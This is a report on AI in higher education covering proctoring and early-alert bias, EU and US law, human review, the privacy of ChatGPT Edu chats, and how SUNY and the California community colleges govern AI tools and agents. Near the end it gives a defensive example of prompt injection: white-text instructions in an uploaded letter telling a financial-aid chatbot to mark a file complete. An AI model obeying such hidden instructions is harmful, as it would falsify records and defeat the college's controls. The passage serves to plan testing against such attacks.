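Proctoring software records a student's webcam, microphone and screen during an exam at home. It flags events such as when it detects a second face, can't find a face, or detects eyes that keep leaving the screen. Some products also analyse keystrokes. An instructor or a trained proctor must usually watch the recording before anyone accuses the student. The *Ogletree* ruling against a bedroom scan concerned privacy, not the accuracy of the flags.

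A small Dutch experiment suggests that proctoring software can miss cheating completely. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) had 30 computer science students take a test, telling six to cheat and five to act nervous. The software flagged none of the six cheaters, and a person who checked independently caught only one. Computer science students probably know more ways around such software than most students do. The experiment also couldn't measure deterrence, which may be the main benefit of proctoring, because the six were told to cheat.

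False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software*, studied 357 students at an American university. The software was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for an instructor's review, and women with the darkest skin were the most likely to be flagged. A likely cause is that face detection works less well on dark skin, particularly in poor light. If the software can't detect a student's face, it may record that she has left the room.

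### Early-alert scores

An early-alert system estimates which students will fail a course or drop out. Purdue University in Indiana began piloting one of the first, Course Signals, in 2007. It combined grades, academic history, demographic details and activity on the course website into a red, yellow or green light on each student's course page. Purdue reported lower failure rates and better retention. But Dutta (2026), in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, recounts a serious objection. Students who took several Course Signals courses had stayed at Purdue long enough to take them, so their retention would have been better even if the lights did nothing.

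Georgia State University has had more convincing results. Since 2012, it has checked more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against about 800 risk factors, and it says the alerts have led to over 250,000 meetings with advisers. Graduation rates rose, and the gaps by race and income narrowed sharply. The university also hired more advisers, so that someone contacted a flagged student within about 48 hours, and gave small grants to students who were on track but owed a modest balance. Dutta argues that this support accounted for much of the effect, and it is hard to tell how much the risk score added.

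An early-warning system can also rank students well and still raise mostly false alarms. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that Wisconsin's system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the study could not rule out that it had no effect. The Markup's *False Alarm* (Feathers, 2023) reported that almost three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. The false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

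*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) tested similar models for colleges on national data about 15,244 students. Both kinds of error varied widely by group.

| Group | Succeeded, but the model predicted failure | Did not succeed, but the model predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

If a college used these predictions to reject applicants, the mistakes would hurt Black and Hispanic students most, but if it used them to offer tutoring, it would more often overlook white and Asian students who needed help.

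Some of that difference arises because the groups complete college at different rates, but false alarm rates can differ even when dropout rates are equal. Suppose a college scores 1,000 students who live on campus and 1,000 who commute, and 200 in each group will drop out. The score relies heavily on how often students log in to the course website. Many commuters have jobs and log in less often, although they do the same coursework.

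| | Residents | Commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will drop out | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 140 | 140 |
| Students who will stay | 800 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 59% |

The score wrongly flags 280 students, 200 of them commuters. Raising the threshold for commuters would reduce their false alarms, but the college would miss more of the 200 who really will leave. Replacing log-ins with a better sign of effort, such as completed assignments, might reduce both kinds of error.

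### Who sees the score, and what follows

A wrong flag does a commuter student little harm if an adviser phones her, asks how she is doing and mentions a grant. She loses ten minutes and may gain some money. But it could do lasting harm if her chemistry professor sees it and stops encouraging her, or if a department uses it to move her to an easier degree.

Dutta warns that a low score can cause the failure it predicted, because the student gets less support. That failure would look like a correct prediction in the college's records, so checking the score's accuracy would not reveal the problem. He also worries about systems that quietly steer first-generation or minority students out of engineering. He proposes showing students more options and letting them choose.

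Colleges can have reasons to misuse a score. In 2016, the student newspaper at Mount St. Mary's University, a private college in Maryland, revealed that the president had planned to use a survey of new students to find those likely to struggle. He wanted 20 to 25 of them to leave before the college had to report its retention figures. The plan didn't involve AI, but an early-alert score would make the same kind of list much easier to produce. A college can reduce the risk by showing scores only to staff who offer support, and by banning the use of scores in grading, discipline and dismissal.

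Students seem to dislike being monitored more than being helped. Han and colleagues showed 132 university students in Australia six video scenarios in which a system detected that a student was struggling. Some scenarios mentioned AI that tracked the student's gaze or read emotions from her face, and others mentioned no sensing. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

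| Statement | No sensing mentioned | Sensing mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The system would make learning easier | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| I feel anxious about using it | 3.03 | 4.22 |
| It is uncomfortable to think it observes my progress | 3.26 | 4.33 |
| I worry about it flagging that I am struggling | 2.70 | 4.00 |

Whether the AI tracked gaze or emotions made no significant difference. Students preferred a hint on the screen to a visit from a teacher, partly because classmates might notice the visit. They ranked autonomy and privacy as their top ethical concerns, ahead of accuracy and fairness, so a more accurate system would not address their main objections.

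The students only imagined using these systems, and they all saw the scenarios without sensing before those with it, which may have increased the contrast. They all spoke English as their first language, so the study can't show how the students most at risk from biased detectors feel about being flagged.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned one of the practices those students saw, the use of AI to infer people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers doubted the science behind such systems and worried about the power that schools and employers hold over the people they watch.

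The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving, so it doesn't apply to software that scans students' written work for signs of sadness or distress. The exception for medical and safety uses is also narrow. It can cover a certified medical device used in therapy, but not general monitoring of stress. A safety use must protect life or health, so preventing fraud doesn't qualify.

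According to *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, from the EU's adult-learning platform EPALE, a school or college may not, for example, use emotion recognition to assess students' attention or to detect anxiety during an admissions test. It may track eye movements to detect unauthorised material in an online exam, provided the software doesn't infer emotions.

Software that claims to detect an *intention* to cheat is harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary, argues for a more protective reading that would cover a tool reporting a student's "likely intent to glance off-screen". The forum's reading is closer to the text of the ban, but a vendor could avoid much of the dispute by reporting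 only what the student did.

The Act permits other sensitive uses but classifies them as high-risk. In education, these are systems that an institution uses to:

- decide admission or assign students to schools and programmes;
- evaluate learning outcomes;
- assess what level of education a student should receive;
- detect forbidden behaviour during tests.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The table applies the draft guidelines, and the examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, to the four uses.

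| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Grading | High-risk if the marks count, but not if the software only averages a teacher's marks |
| AI-text detection | Plagiarism checks on homework are outside the exam category, and detectors used on homework probably are too |
| Proctoring | High-risk, with an exemption for a tool that only confirms a human proctor's suspicion |
| Early alerts | Usually outside if they only inform teachers about progress, but high-risk if they decide a student's level or placement |

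The treatment of early alerts leaves a large gap, because a score can change how teachers treat a student even when no formal decision depends on it. The proctoring exemption is also questionable, because the Commission says listed systems that profile people are always high-risk, and a tool that compares a student's keystrokes with known cheating patterns appears to profile the student.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for all the education uses to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. After that date, a private college could therefore keep using an old, unchanged proctoring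 product, but a public university that counts as a public authority could not.

### American civil-rights law

The United States has no equivalent list of high-risk uses, but general laws forbid discrimination in schools and colleges that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin, Title IX covers sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability. The Federation of American Scientists argues that biased historical data can bring AI systems into conflict with all three laws and with federal special-education law.

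These laws usually apply after the harm is done, and bias in a score can be hard to challenge. Suppose most of the commuters in the example are Hispanic, and the score wrongly flags Hispanic students far more often even though the college didn't use ethnicity to calculate it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so the students would have to prove that the college discriminated on purpose. Federal agencies could still act, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

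Students with disabilities may have a clearer legal basis for objecting, because Section 504 can require a college to make reasonable adjustments. If proctoring software keeps flagging a student's tic, she can ask for another way to take the exam, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

The law also makes this bias harder to correct. Setting a different threshold for Hispanic students could even out the false alarms, but treating students differently because of their ethnicity is legally risky. Checking error rates by group is much safer than changing scores by group, and the federation wants schools to run this check every year for any risk score they are allowed to use. In the EU, the 2026 amendments make checking easier by letting more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias.

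### Does human review correct the mistakes?

Both systems rely heavily on people to catch errors. The EU's data-protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and the federation's proposal for American schools has a similar rule. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, although high-risk systems must have it.

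In medicine, suggestions from an AI system can strongly influence even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. An instructor who reviews a few flags a year has far less practice at judging them than a radiologist has at reading scans, though she may know the student.

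People don't always trust a machine more than they trust a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, showed Dutch participants predictions from an algorithm or a human expert, then asked which teacher should lose her contract. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful.

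If reviewers follow advice selectively, they can add to a score's bias. Suppose they clear 90% of the residents' false alarms in the early-alert example but only 60% of the commuters'. That leaves 8 residents and 80 commuters wrongly flagged. Review would cut the total from 280 to 88, but commuters would go from being two and a half times as likely as residents to be wrongly flagged to ten times as likely.

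An instructor who sees the software's mark before marking an essay may simply look for reasons to agree with it. Marking the essay first gives her an opinion of her own to compare with the software's. She also needs evidence that the software didn't produce. Rereading a flagged essay is rarely enough, because even specialists did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written coursework in research cited by Chowdhury and Khan. The instructor would learn much more from earlier drafts or from asking the student to explain her argument.

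A student can't answer a flag she doesn't know about, so she should see the evidence and have a chance to respond before anyone decides. The reviewer needs enough time to listen and the authority to overrule the software. Colleges can check whether reviewers use that authority by counting how often they reject a flag. They can also give reviewers essays that students wrote under supervision, marked as if the software had flagged them. If reviewers uphold those flags, the review isn't protecting students from false accusations.

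## Who can read students' chats when a public college provides the chatbot?

A public college that licenses a chatbot for its students can often access what they type, even if it has promised not to look. Classmates and instructors normally can't. The company that runs the chatbot stores the conversations, and a court can order the college to hand them over. Three large public systems, California State University, the University of Colorado and the University of California, have licensed ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that a college manages for its members.

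### Three university licences

California State University (CSU) first gave its students and staff ChatGPT in 2025. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reports that CSU paid about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first six months, then $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year. CSU renewed the contract in 2026.

| | California State | Colorado | University of California |
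|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Three more years, with an option to cancel each year | Three years from January 2026, renewable each year | 1 December 2026 to 1 December 2027 |
| Cost | $13 million a year | The system office pays for the first year | $1.2 million a year |
| Who gets it | Up to 675,000 users, including students for up to a year after they graduate | Eligible students and staff, who must first take a 30-minute course at the Boulder campus | All students and faculty |

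California State University says data privacy was its highest consideration when it renewed. Continuity came second, because students and staff were already using ChatGPT in courses and research. It also compared prices. OpenAI charged $1.60 per user, while the closest competitor offered $8 per user per month. The total cost implies that $1.60 is a monthly price too:

$13,000,000 ÷ (675,000 users × 12 months) ≈ $1.60

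At $8, the same accounts would have cost almost $65 million a year, and the campuses or the users would have had to pay, so price may have mattered more than the university's ranking suggests. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that an assistant vice chancellor said California State originally chose OpenAI because it was the least costly option. The university also says OpenAI offers the strongest security possible, but its explanation doesn't compare OpenAI with other suppliers.

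Supporters argue that students will use chatbots anyway, so a college should offer a safer one. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) supports the first part of this argument, reporting that more than 28,000 people at the university had already registered ChatGPT accounts with their university email addresses. According to Local News Matters (2026), Nik Janos and Zach Justus, professors at California State's Chico campus, wrote that people would have less privacy without ChatGPT Edu. The argument is convincing about what OpenAI may do with the chats but weaker about who at the college can read them, because a personal account normally has no college administrator.

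More than 1,600 California State faculty, students and alumni signed a petition against the renewal, according to Mills Rodrigo's *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (2026). Many objected to spending about $17 million on a chatbot while campuses were closing departments. Others worried about learning, the environment or OpenAI's work for the Department of Defense. The faculty union has asked for data-protection rules and a right to opt out of new classroom technology. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, told NPR that refusal "needs to be a position that's on the table" (*This big university system is embracing AI*, 2026).

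Student and faculty representatives have also raised concerns about how the systems made these decisions. California State says that its AI advisory committee and three subcommittees unanimously recommended the renewal, but an officer of the Cal State Student Association said nobody had consulted the students before the first contract. At the University of California, the Academic Senate learned of the final decision an hour before the public did, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). Susannah Scott, who chairs the Senate's Academic Council, wrote that faculty differed on the deal but shared a concern about how the university had made the decision, and that critical questions about how campuses would introduce the product remained open. The answers could affect privacy, because each college chooses its own settings for access and storage.

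### Who might see a chat

Suppose a student at San Diego State, a California State campus, asks ChatGPT Edu for help with a psychology paper and mentions that she takes antidepressants. The table shows who might see that chat and what kind of limit applies to each.

| Who | What they could see | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | What she shares, and possibly some details of coding projects | Technical, but it depends on settings |
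| Instructors | The same as classmates | Technical, plus the university's promise |
| Campus staff who view usage reports | Her name and how much she uses ChatGPT, but not her messages | Technical for the messages, only a promise for the rest |
| Campus staff with compliance access | The whole chat | Only a promise |
| OpenAI | The whole chat | Contract, which limits how OpenAI uses it |
| Courts and police | Whatever a valid legal order covers | Legal procedure |
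| People using open-records law | Probably nothing, because she is a student | State law and FERPA |

A professor has no special access to a student's chats. OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes four roles: member, analytics viewer, admin and owner. A professor would ordinarily be a member, like the student, and members have no administrative powers. The professor could still ask the student to share a chat, and a student who wants a good grade may find it hard to say no.

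OpenAI needs the text of a chat to produce an answer. It encrypts chats in storage and in transit, which protects them from thieves, but OpenAI can still read them. The contract therefore has to limit what the company does with them. Under California State's first contract, OpenAI could not use chats to train its models or improve its services, according to Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ*. CU Boulder also says that OpenAI does not train its models on chats, sell the data or use it for advertising.

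OpenAI can still process chats that it is barred from using to train models. Its privacy page, as archived in July 2026 by the website ConductAtlas, allows the company to run customers' data through automated classifiers and safety tools, partly to learn how people use its services. A program could therefore classify the student's remark about antidepressants.

OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT Edu conversations by default, but its *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns that an administrator may be able to opt in to sharing users' data to improve the company's models. A contract clause forbidding this is safer than a default setting, which an administrator could change without telling students.

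### San Diego State's promise and OpenAI's documentation

San Diego State University promises in its *SDSU Statement on Generative AI (GenAI) Privacy* that neither it nor California State will monitor, access or track individual use of ChatGPT Edu, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. The university says it can see only basic account information and anonymous totals, such as the number of users and prompts. It adds that monitoring individuals would be contrary to the "enhanced privacy architecture" of these tools.

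OpenAI's current documentation describes much broader access, under which an administrator may be able to read, export, audit, keep and delete a user's prompts, uploaded files, answers and chat history. The college gets this access through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, which supplies chat records to software that lawyers use to search for evidence and security staff use to search for leaks. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that only a workspace owner can grant access to messages, and that OpenAI logs each authorised request. Those logs could help prove that a staff member had read chats out of curiosity, if someone checked them.

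The student has little control over who can read her chats. She can lock a chat with a PIN, but it still appears in the compliance records. She can also delete it, which at Boulder removes the chat from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, apart from legal and security exceptions. The Compliance Platform also keeps its logs for 30 days, but a college can continuously download them and store them for as long as its own policy allows. If San Diego State did that, it could still have a copy of a chat she had deleted.

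Usage reports are less intrusive, but they are not anonymous. According to OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a college can export each user's name, email address, number of messages, rank by number of messages and last day of activity. Another report lists the names and descriptions of projects, which are folders for related chats, along with the creator's email address when available. A project called "Appeal against my suspension" would reveal sensitive information about a student even if nobody opened a chat.

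Boulder is more open about this. CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* lists the information the university collects about each user, including message counts and rankings, and says the data cover the last 90 days. The university also says it cannot see individual conversations, although it explains elsewhere that its security staff may be asked to obtain specific data from OpenAI for legal or compliance reasons. "Cannot" seems to mean that staff have no routine access.

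San Diego State may be keeping its promise by giving nobody the compliance permission and ignoring the named reports. Its statement is undated, so it could also be older than some of these features. But a student who reads it could easily conclude that the software prevents monitoring, when she is relying on the university's decision not to monitor.

The university makes two exceptions. A court or law-enforcement agency can compel it to provide specific data for an investigation or legal proceeding, and the university may search chats in rare cases to deal with a critical cybersecurity threat. Its lawyers must first confirm that the request is valid, and designated security staff then carry out a narrow search. The statement does not cover how often the university has used either exception.

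Neither exception covers suspected cheating. If the student's professor believes that ChatGPT wrote her paper, the statement gives the university no grounds to open her chats. Boulder's exception for "legal or compliance purposes" is broader, and an official might argue that it includes investigations of academic misconduct. The security exception at San Diego State also needs watching, because the university can use it without an outside order.

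These promises matter because federal privacy law does little to stop a college's staff from reading students' chats. If a chat is an education record, FERPA allows staff with a legitimate educational interest to see it without the student's consent. The promises may also help a student in court. The Lawrence school district argued that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their school accounts, but a public university would find that harder to argue after telling students that it doesn't look at their chats.

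OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make colleges responsible for getting any consent they need before administrators access, share or remove users' content. The University of California's *OpenAI* (2024), a notice about an earlier agreement, says that campuses must issue terms of use to everyone who uses the service. Under UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services*, written for that agreement, anyone who uses the product consents to the university and OpenAI "processing and storing" what they enter. A student might reasonably think this covers running the chatbot but doesn't allow an administrator to read her chats.

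### Personal accounts and college email addresses

A student can keep her chats away from the college by using a personal account, as OpenAI suggests. She should register it with a private email address, because OpenAI says that when an organisation claims or verifies its email domain, accounts under that domain may become managed accounts. Managed accounts give administrators the access described above.

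This could affect many of the 28,000 people at Boulder who had already signed up with a university address. Boulder says they can move their accounts into its workspace after taking the training course. They can't switch the account to a private address, because OpenAI doesn't currently support this for addresses connected with a verified workspace. When California State introduced ChatGPT Edu in 2025, the Fullerton campus told people who already had accounts under their university address that they would have to move their content across. A student could have started such an account in her first year to ask about her health, before she knew that the college might later manage it.

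If a student uses a private account, OpenAI's ordinary terms apply, so she loses the protections her college negotiated, including the contractual ban on using her chats for training.

### Project names at Oxford and other universities

In March 2026, Fast Company reported that thousands of people at several universities could see the names of colleagues' projects, including private ones, and some information about their activity (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers’ project metadata across universities (exclusive)*). This was more than most people expected others to see. The problem affected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can connect to a user's projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code.

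Luc Rocher, an associate professor at the University of Oxford, discovered that he could see how many times people had used ChatGPT on a project and when those conversations began. From this he worked out that a student was using OpenAI's tools on an article for submission, and the student confirmed it. Rocher reported the problem to Oxford and OpenAI, considered both responses inadequate, and went to Fast Company.

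Stokel-Walker reports that no private code or other project contents reached unauthorised users. The exposure was internal to each university and affected people who had connected GitHub to Codex, so it would not have affected the student with the psychology paper. Another Oxford researcher told Fast Company that the exposure was broad but limited in depth. But a project name can reveal an unpublished idea to a rival in the same department.

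The cause seems to have been a misunderstanding about what the product shared. BYU, a private university in Utah, warns users that new Codex environments are visible to the whole workspace unless they choose "Only you". BYU's warning is about the code itself, but Fast Company found that only names and activity were visible. A private default would have protected people who never read such a warning.

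The University of Oxford tells users that their interactions are "private and accessible only to you", much like their university email. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, since an employer can often search a work email account. Rocher's discovery shows that colleagues could learn something about another person's chats, though not that anyone could read them. Boulder avoided this risk at the time because it did not plan to introduce Codex until August 2026 or later.

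### Staff chats and student chats under open-records law

California's open-records law covers writing that relates to "the conduct of the public's business" and that a public agency prepares, owns, uses or keeps. Whether a chat is covered usually depends on what it was for, though an employee's chats are much more likely to be covered than a student's.

| Chat | Likely treatment in California |
|---|---|
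| A dean asks for help planning the closure of a department | Public record, although an exemption for drafts may apply |
| An adviser asks how to answer a named student's complaint | Public record, but the university should remove what would identify the student |
| A dean asks for a dinner recipe | Probably not a public record |
| A student asks for help with her psychology paper | Probably not a public record, and FERPA may protect it as well |
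| A student employee drafts replies for the admissions office | Probably treated like a staff chat |

In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that public employees' messages about public business can be public records even when they are in private accounts. The same reasoning would probably apply if a dean planned the closure in his own ChatGPT account.

The student has two separate protections. Her request for help with a paper is her own work, not university business, which is a reason not to treat it as a public record. If someone argued that the chat is a public record because the university keeps it, that same fact would support treating it as an education record under FERPA, since the chat is about her and OpenAI stores it for the university. This second protection is uncertain because courts have disagreed about whether FERPA overrides state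 disclosure laws.

Boulder tells users that it follows the Colorado Open Records Act and applies its exceptions to protect individual privacy "whenever possible". San Diego State's list of exceptions doesn't mention records requests, but California's public records law still applies to the university. An employee who relied on the no-monitoring statement could be surprised if a journalist requested a chat and the university had to search for it.

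LAist used public records requests to find out what California State paid under its first contract. Mills Rodrigo describes planning documents that a former student obtained the same way, about the university's work with technology companies. These records concern the university's decisions, not what anyone typed into ChatGPT. But in 2025, public broadcasters in Washington State used records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations by city employees in Everett and Bellingham.

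A college that receives a similar request will have to separate public business from private questions and remove students' details, which could take a long time if staff use one account for everything. Delay is also risky; the Lawrence district delayed, and a judge ordered it to pay the students' legal costs. Usage data may be easier to request than chats. Boulder's records rank users by the number of messages they send, so a newspaper could ask which administrators use ChatGPT most, and the university might struggle to argue that the ranking reveals anything private.

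## How do public college systems enforce their own rules?

San Diego State's promise not to monitor students' chats works only if its staff keep it. A public college system can enforce a rule about AI by refusing to buy a product, blocking its access to student records, closing an account or disciplining an employee. Each of these requires someone who knows the product exists and has the authority to stop it. The State University of New York (SUNY) has a binding policy that leaves most of the detail to its campuses, while the California Community Colleges have much more detailed advice that their colleges don't have to follow.

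### SUNY's systemwide policy

SUNY's trustees adopted the policy on 30 April 2026, at a special meeting for which they waived the usual seven days' notice. According to the SUNY Board of Trustees' *Minutes of a Meeting* (2026), Chancellor John King described it as a risk-based framework for evaluating AI tools. The trustees heard his explanation and approved the policy in about four minutes of public session. Campus leaders, experts and faculty representatives had already commented on it.

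According to the trustees' resolution, the policy aims to protect privacy, manage risk, and promote accountability, safety and equity. Phil Hill, an analyst who writes the newsletter On EdTech, quotes the policy's principle that "ultimate accountability" for what an AI system does must rest with people. Another principle covers AI literacy. The policy leaves rules about teaching to shared governance, in which elected faculty bodies take part in a university's decisions.

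EdTech's *What SUNY’s Systemwide AI Policy Means for Public University IT Leaders* (2026) lists the minimum that each campus policy must do:

- make clear who is responsible for AI on campus;
- provide training in safe and responsible use;
- add purchasing safeguards that protect SUNY's data and prevent biased uses of AI.

Campuses must also allow for the differences between teaching, research and administration, supervise riskier systems more closely and review their policies regularly. They have until 31 December 2026, though a campus may get one two-month extension.

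The purchasing safeguards are meant to keep SUNY in control of data and decisions. Jesse Sloman, its chief information security officer, told EdTech that companies should not train outside models on students' data except under "narrow, contractually defined terms". Contracts should also preserve SUNY's authority to make its own decisions. But Hill points out that campuses need to add the new contract language only "to the extent possible". A campus could therefore ask a large supplier for better terms, be refused and sign anyway.

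The trustees' resolution applies the policy to SUNY's state-operated campuses and only recommends it to community colleges, which make up 30 of the 64 campuses, although EdTech describes the deadline as applying to all 64. One of the community colleges, Sullivan, put the framework before a board committee three weeks later. SUNY Sullivan's *UPDATED Agenda* (2026) lists it for discussion rather than action.

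A community college can still have stricter rules than SUNY requires. Suffolk County Community College's *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy* (2025) was in force ten months before the trustees voted. Anyone there who wants to upload college data to an AI system needs written approval from the vice president for information technology, the official responsible for that data, and the vice president in charge of the area. The approval must specify what the user may do with the data.

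State-operated campuses also have to follow rules from outside SUNY. SUNY Geneseo's *Statement on AI* notes that the college is a "State Entity", so it must follow New York State's *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). That policy bars automated systems from making final decisions and requires staff to oversee the systems. These rules apply to Geneseo regardless of what the college writes by December.

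### California's advice to its community colleges

On 14 May 2026 the California Community Colleges' central office sent its 116 colleges a memo on AI safety, *AI Memo Series, Part 2* (Hayward, 2026). The memo encourages colleges to review its guidelines before the end of term and recommends that districts adopt its safeguards, but it sets no deadline for adopting them and no penalty for districts that don't.

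Before a college connects an AI tool to its course website or another central system, staff should read the contract and terms of use and confirm that the tool protects privacy and meets WCAG 2.2 Level AA, a standard for making websites usable by disabled people. They should recheck the settings from time to time, because vendors change their terms.

Nobody should enter students' identifying details or grades in a public tool or one the college hasn't vetted. The memo asks users to review their tools' settings at least monthly and to turn off the use of their data for training where they can. That is a lot to ask of a part-time instructor who uses five or six tools. A college could achieve more by setting the defaults itself, and the memo advises colleges to start with institutional licences that protect data.

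Any AI system that deals directly with students should have a way to escalate problems to a staff member, and the college should test it. The memo's example is a financial-aid chatbot that gives a student the wrong information about a policy.

The memo is strictest about agents, which can send messages and change records as well as write text. It distinguishes agents that the college manages from those that people install themselves, such as web browsers that can click through pages on a user's behalf. An employee logged in to the student-records system could give such a browser access to everything she can see. Hayward therefore advises against installing these browser extensions on devices used for confidential records, and against letting an agent take over an administrator's login.

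For agents the college manages, the memo recommends that:

- a person authorises each action at first, and the agent gains more freedom only as it proves reliable;
- the college specifies which tools the agent may use and which data it may read or change;
- logs record each action under the name of the employee who gave the agent its authority;
- the college labels any message or process in which an agent played a part.

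Hayward compares a new agent to an untrained employee but does not specify how many successes would justify more freedom. A short trial proves little, because an agent that makes a mistake in 3% of its updates still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it then updated 10,000 records without supervision, it would damage about 300 of them.

Logging an AI agent's actions under an employee's name gives investigators someone to ask. But if the log shows only her name, she may appear to have made a change she never saw. The log should also show that an agent acted and which permission it used.

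### A financial-aid chatbot, from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose a state-operated SUNY college wants a chatbot to answer students' questions about grants and loans. It will start with general questions, and the aid office hopes it will later look up a student's own file. The table shows one way the college could divide responsibility, using SUNY's minimum duties and California's advice. SUNY leaves the exact roles to each campus.

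| Point | Who can say no | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | An AI or security officer outside the aid office | The rating and the reasons for it |
| Privacy and accessibility review | Security staff, accessibility staff and the official responsible for aid records | Written approval that lists the data the chatbot may use |
| Contract | The purchasing office, on legal advice | The signed terms, and any the vendor refused |
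| Access settings | The IT administrator | A list of the chatbot's permissions |
| Testing | The director of financial aid | The test questions, answers and failures |
| Launch | The vice president responsible for financial aid | A dated approval and the notice to students |
| Logs | The IT administrator, who can suspend the chatbot | Conversations, actions and the responsible employee |
| Complaint | An official who can overrule the chatbot's answer | The complaint, the finding and any correction |
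| Withdrawal | The vice president, who can refuse to renew | The reason, and the vendor's confirmation of deletion |

The *risk rating* determines how much scrutiny a project gets. A chatbot that explains an application deadline is fairly safe. One that reads a student's family income needs more protection, and one that decides who gets an emergency grant would break the state's ban on automated final decisions. Somebody outside the aid office should assign the rating, because the office wants its chatbot soon and so has a reason to call the project low-risk.

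Even if the college already has a licence for the underlying AI model, the project still needs a privacy review. SUNY Plattsburgh tells its staff that access through the university is "not blanket approval for all data", and that its technology office must review each use of protected information. Under Suffolk's rule, the aid director could also stop the project, because she is probably the official responsible for the data. The accessibility reviewer should try the chatbot with a screen reader, since a blind student who can't use it may have to wait for an appointment while her classmates get an instant answer.

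The college can still walk away at the contract stage. The purchasing office should ask for the limits on using data for AI training and the deletion terms found in stricter school contracts. It should also ask what the vendor's next update will let the chatbot do. If the vendor refuses a term, a written record of the refusal will help the next campus that negotiates with that vendor.

Access settings can enforce a promise technically. If the chatbot has no permission to read aid files, a badly worded instruction can't make it reveal one. For trials, California's memo recommends an isolated copy of the system and a login that can't change records.

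Testing should include attempts at prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in ordinary text. For example, a student might upload a letter from her employer with a line in white type that tells the chatbot to mark her file as complete. Staff should also test the escalation path by asking for a person and seeing whether anyone answers. Venu Govindaraju, a professor at SUNY's Buffalo campus, says in the University at Buffalo's *SUNY sets systemwide AI policy* (2026) that whoever takes over an AI tool needs to understand how it works. An aid director who doesn't understand a tool has little basis for refusing to approve it.

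When a college launches a chatbot, it tells students that they are talking to a machine and how to reach a person. After that, the chatbot's logs are the college's main evidence of what happened. The logs also contain students' questions about debt and family trouble, so the college has to limit who may read them and how long it keeps them.

Suppose a student with a grant of $3,600 a term asks whether she can drop a course, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that it won't affect her grant. She goes from 12 credits to 9, and the grant falls in proportion:

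$3,600 × 9 ÷ 12 = $2,700

She has lost $900. When she complains, she can use the log to show that she relied on the chatbot, which would be hard to prove without it. The official who hears her complaint needs the authority to correct the mistake and should check whether other students received the same answer. SUNY's three minimum duties don't include a complaints process. USU's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* does require correction, complaint and appeal for student-facing AI with serious effects, but USU is a private university outside both systems.

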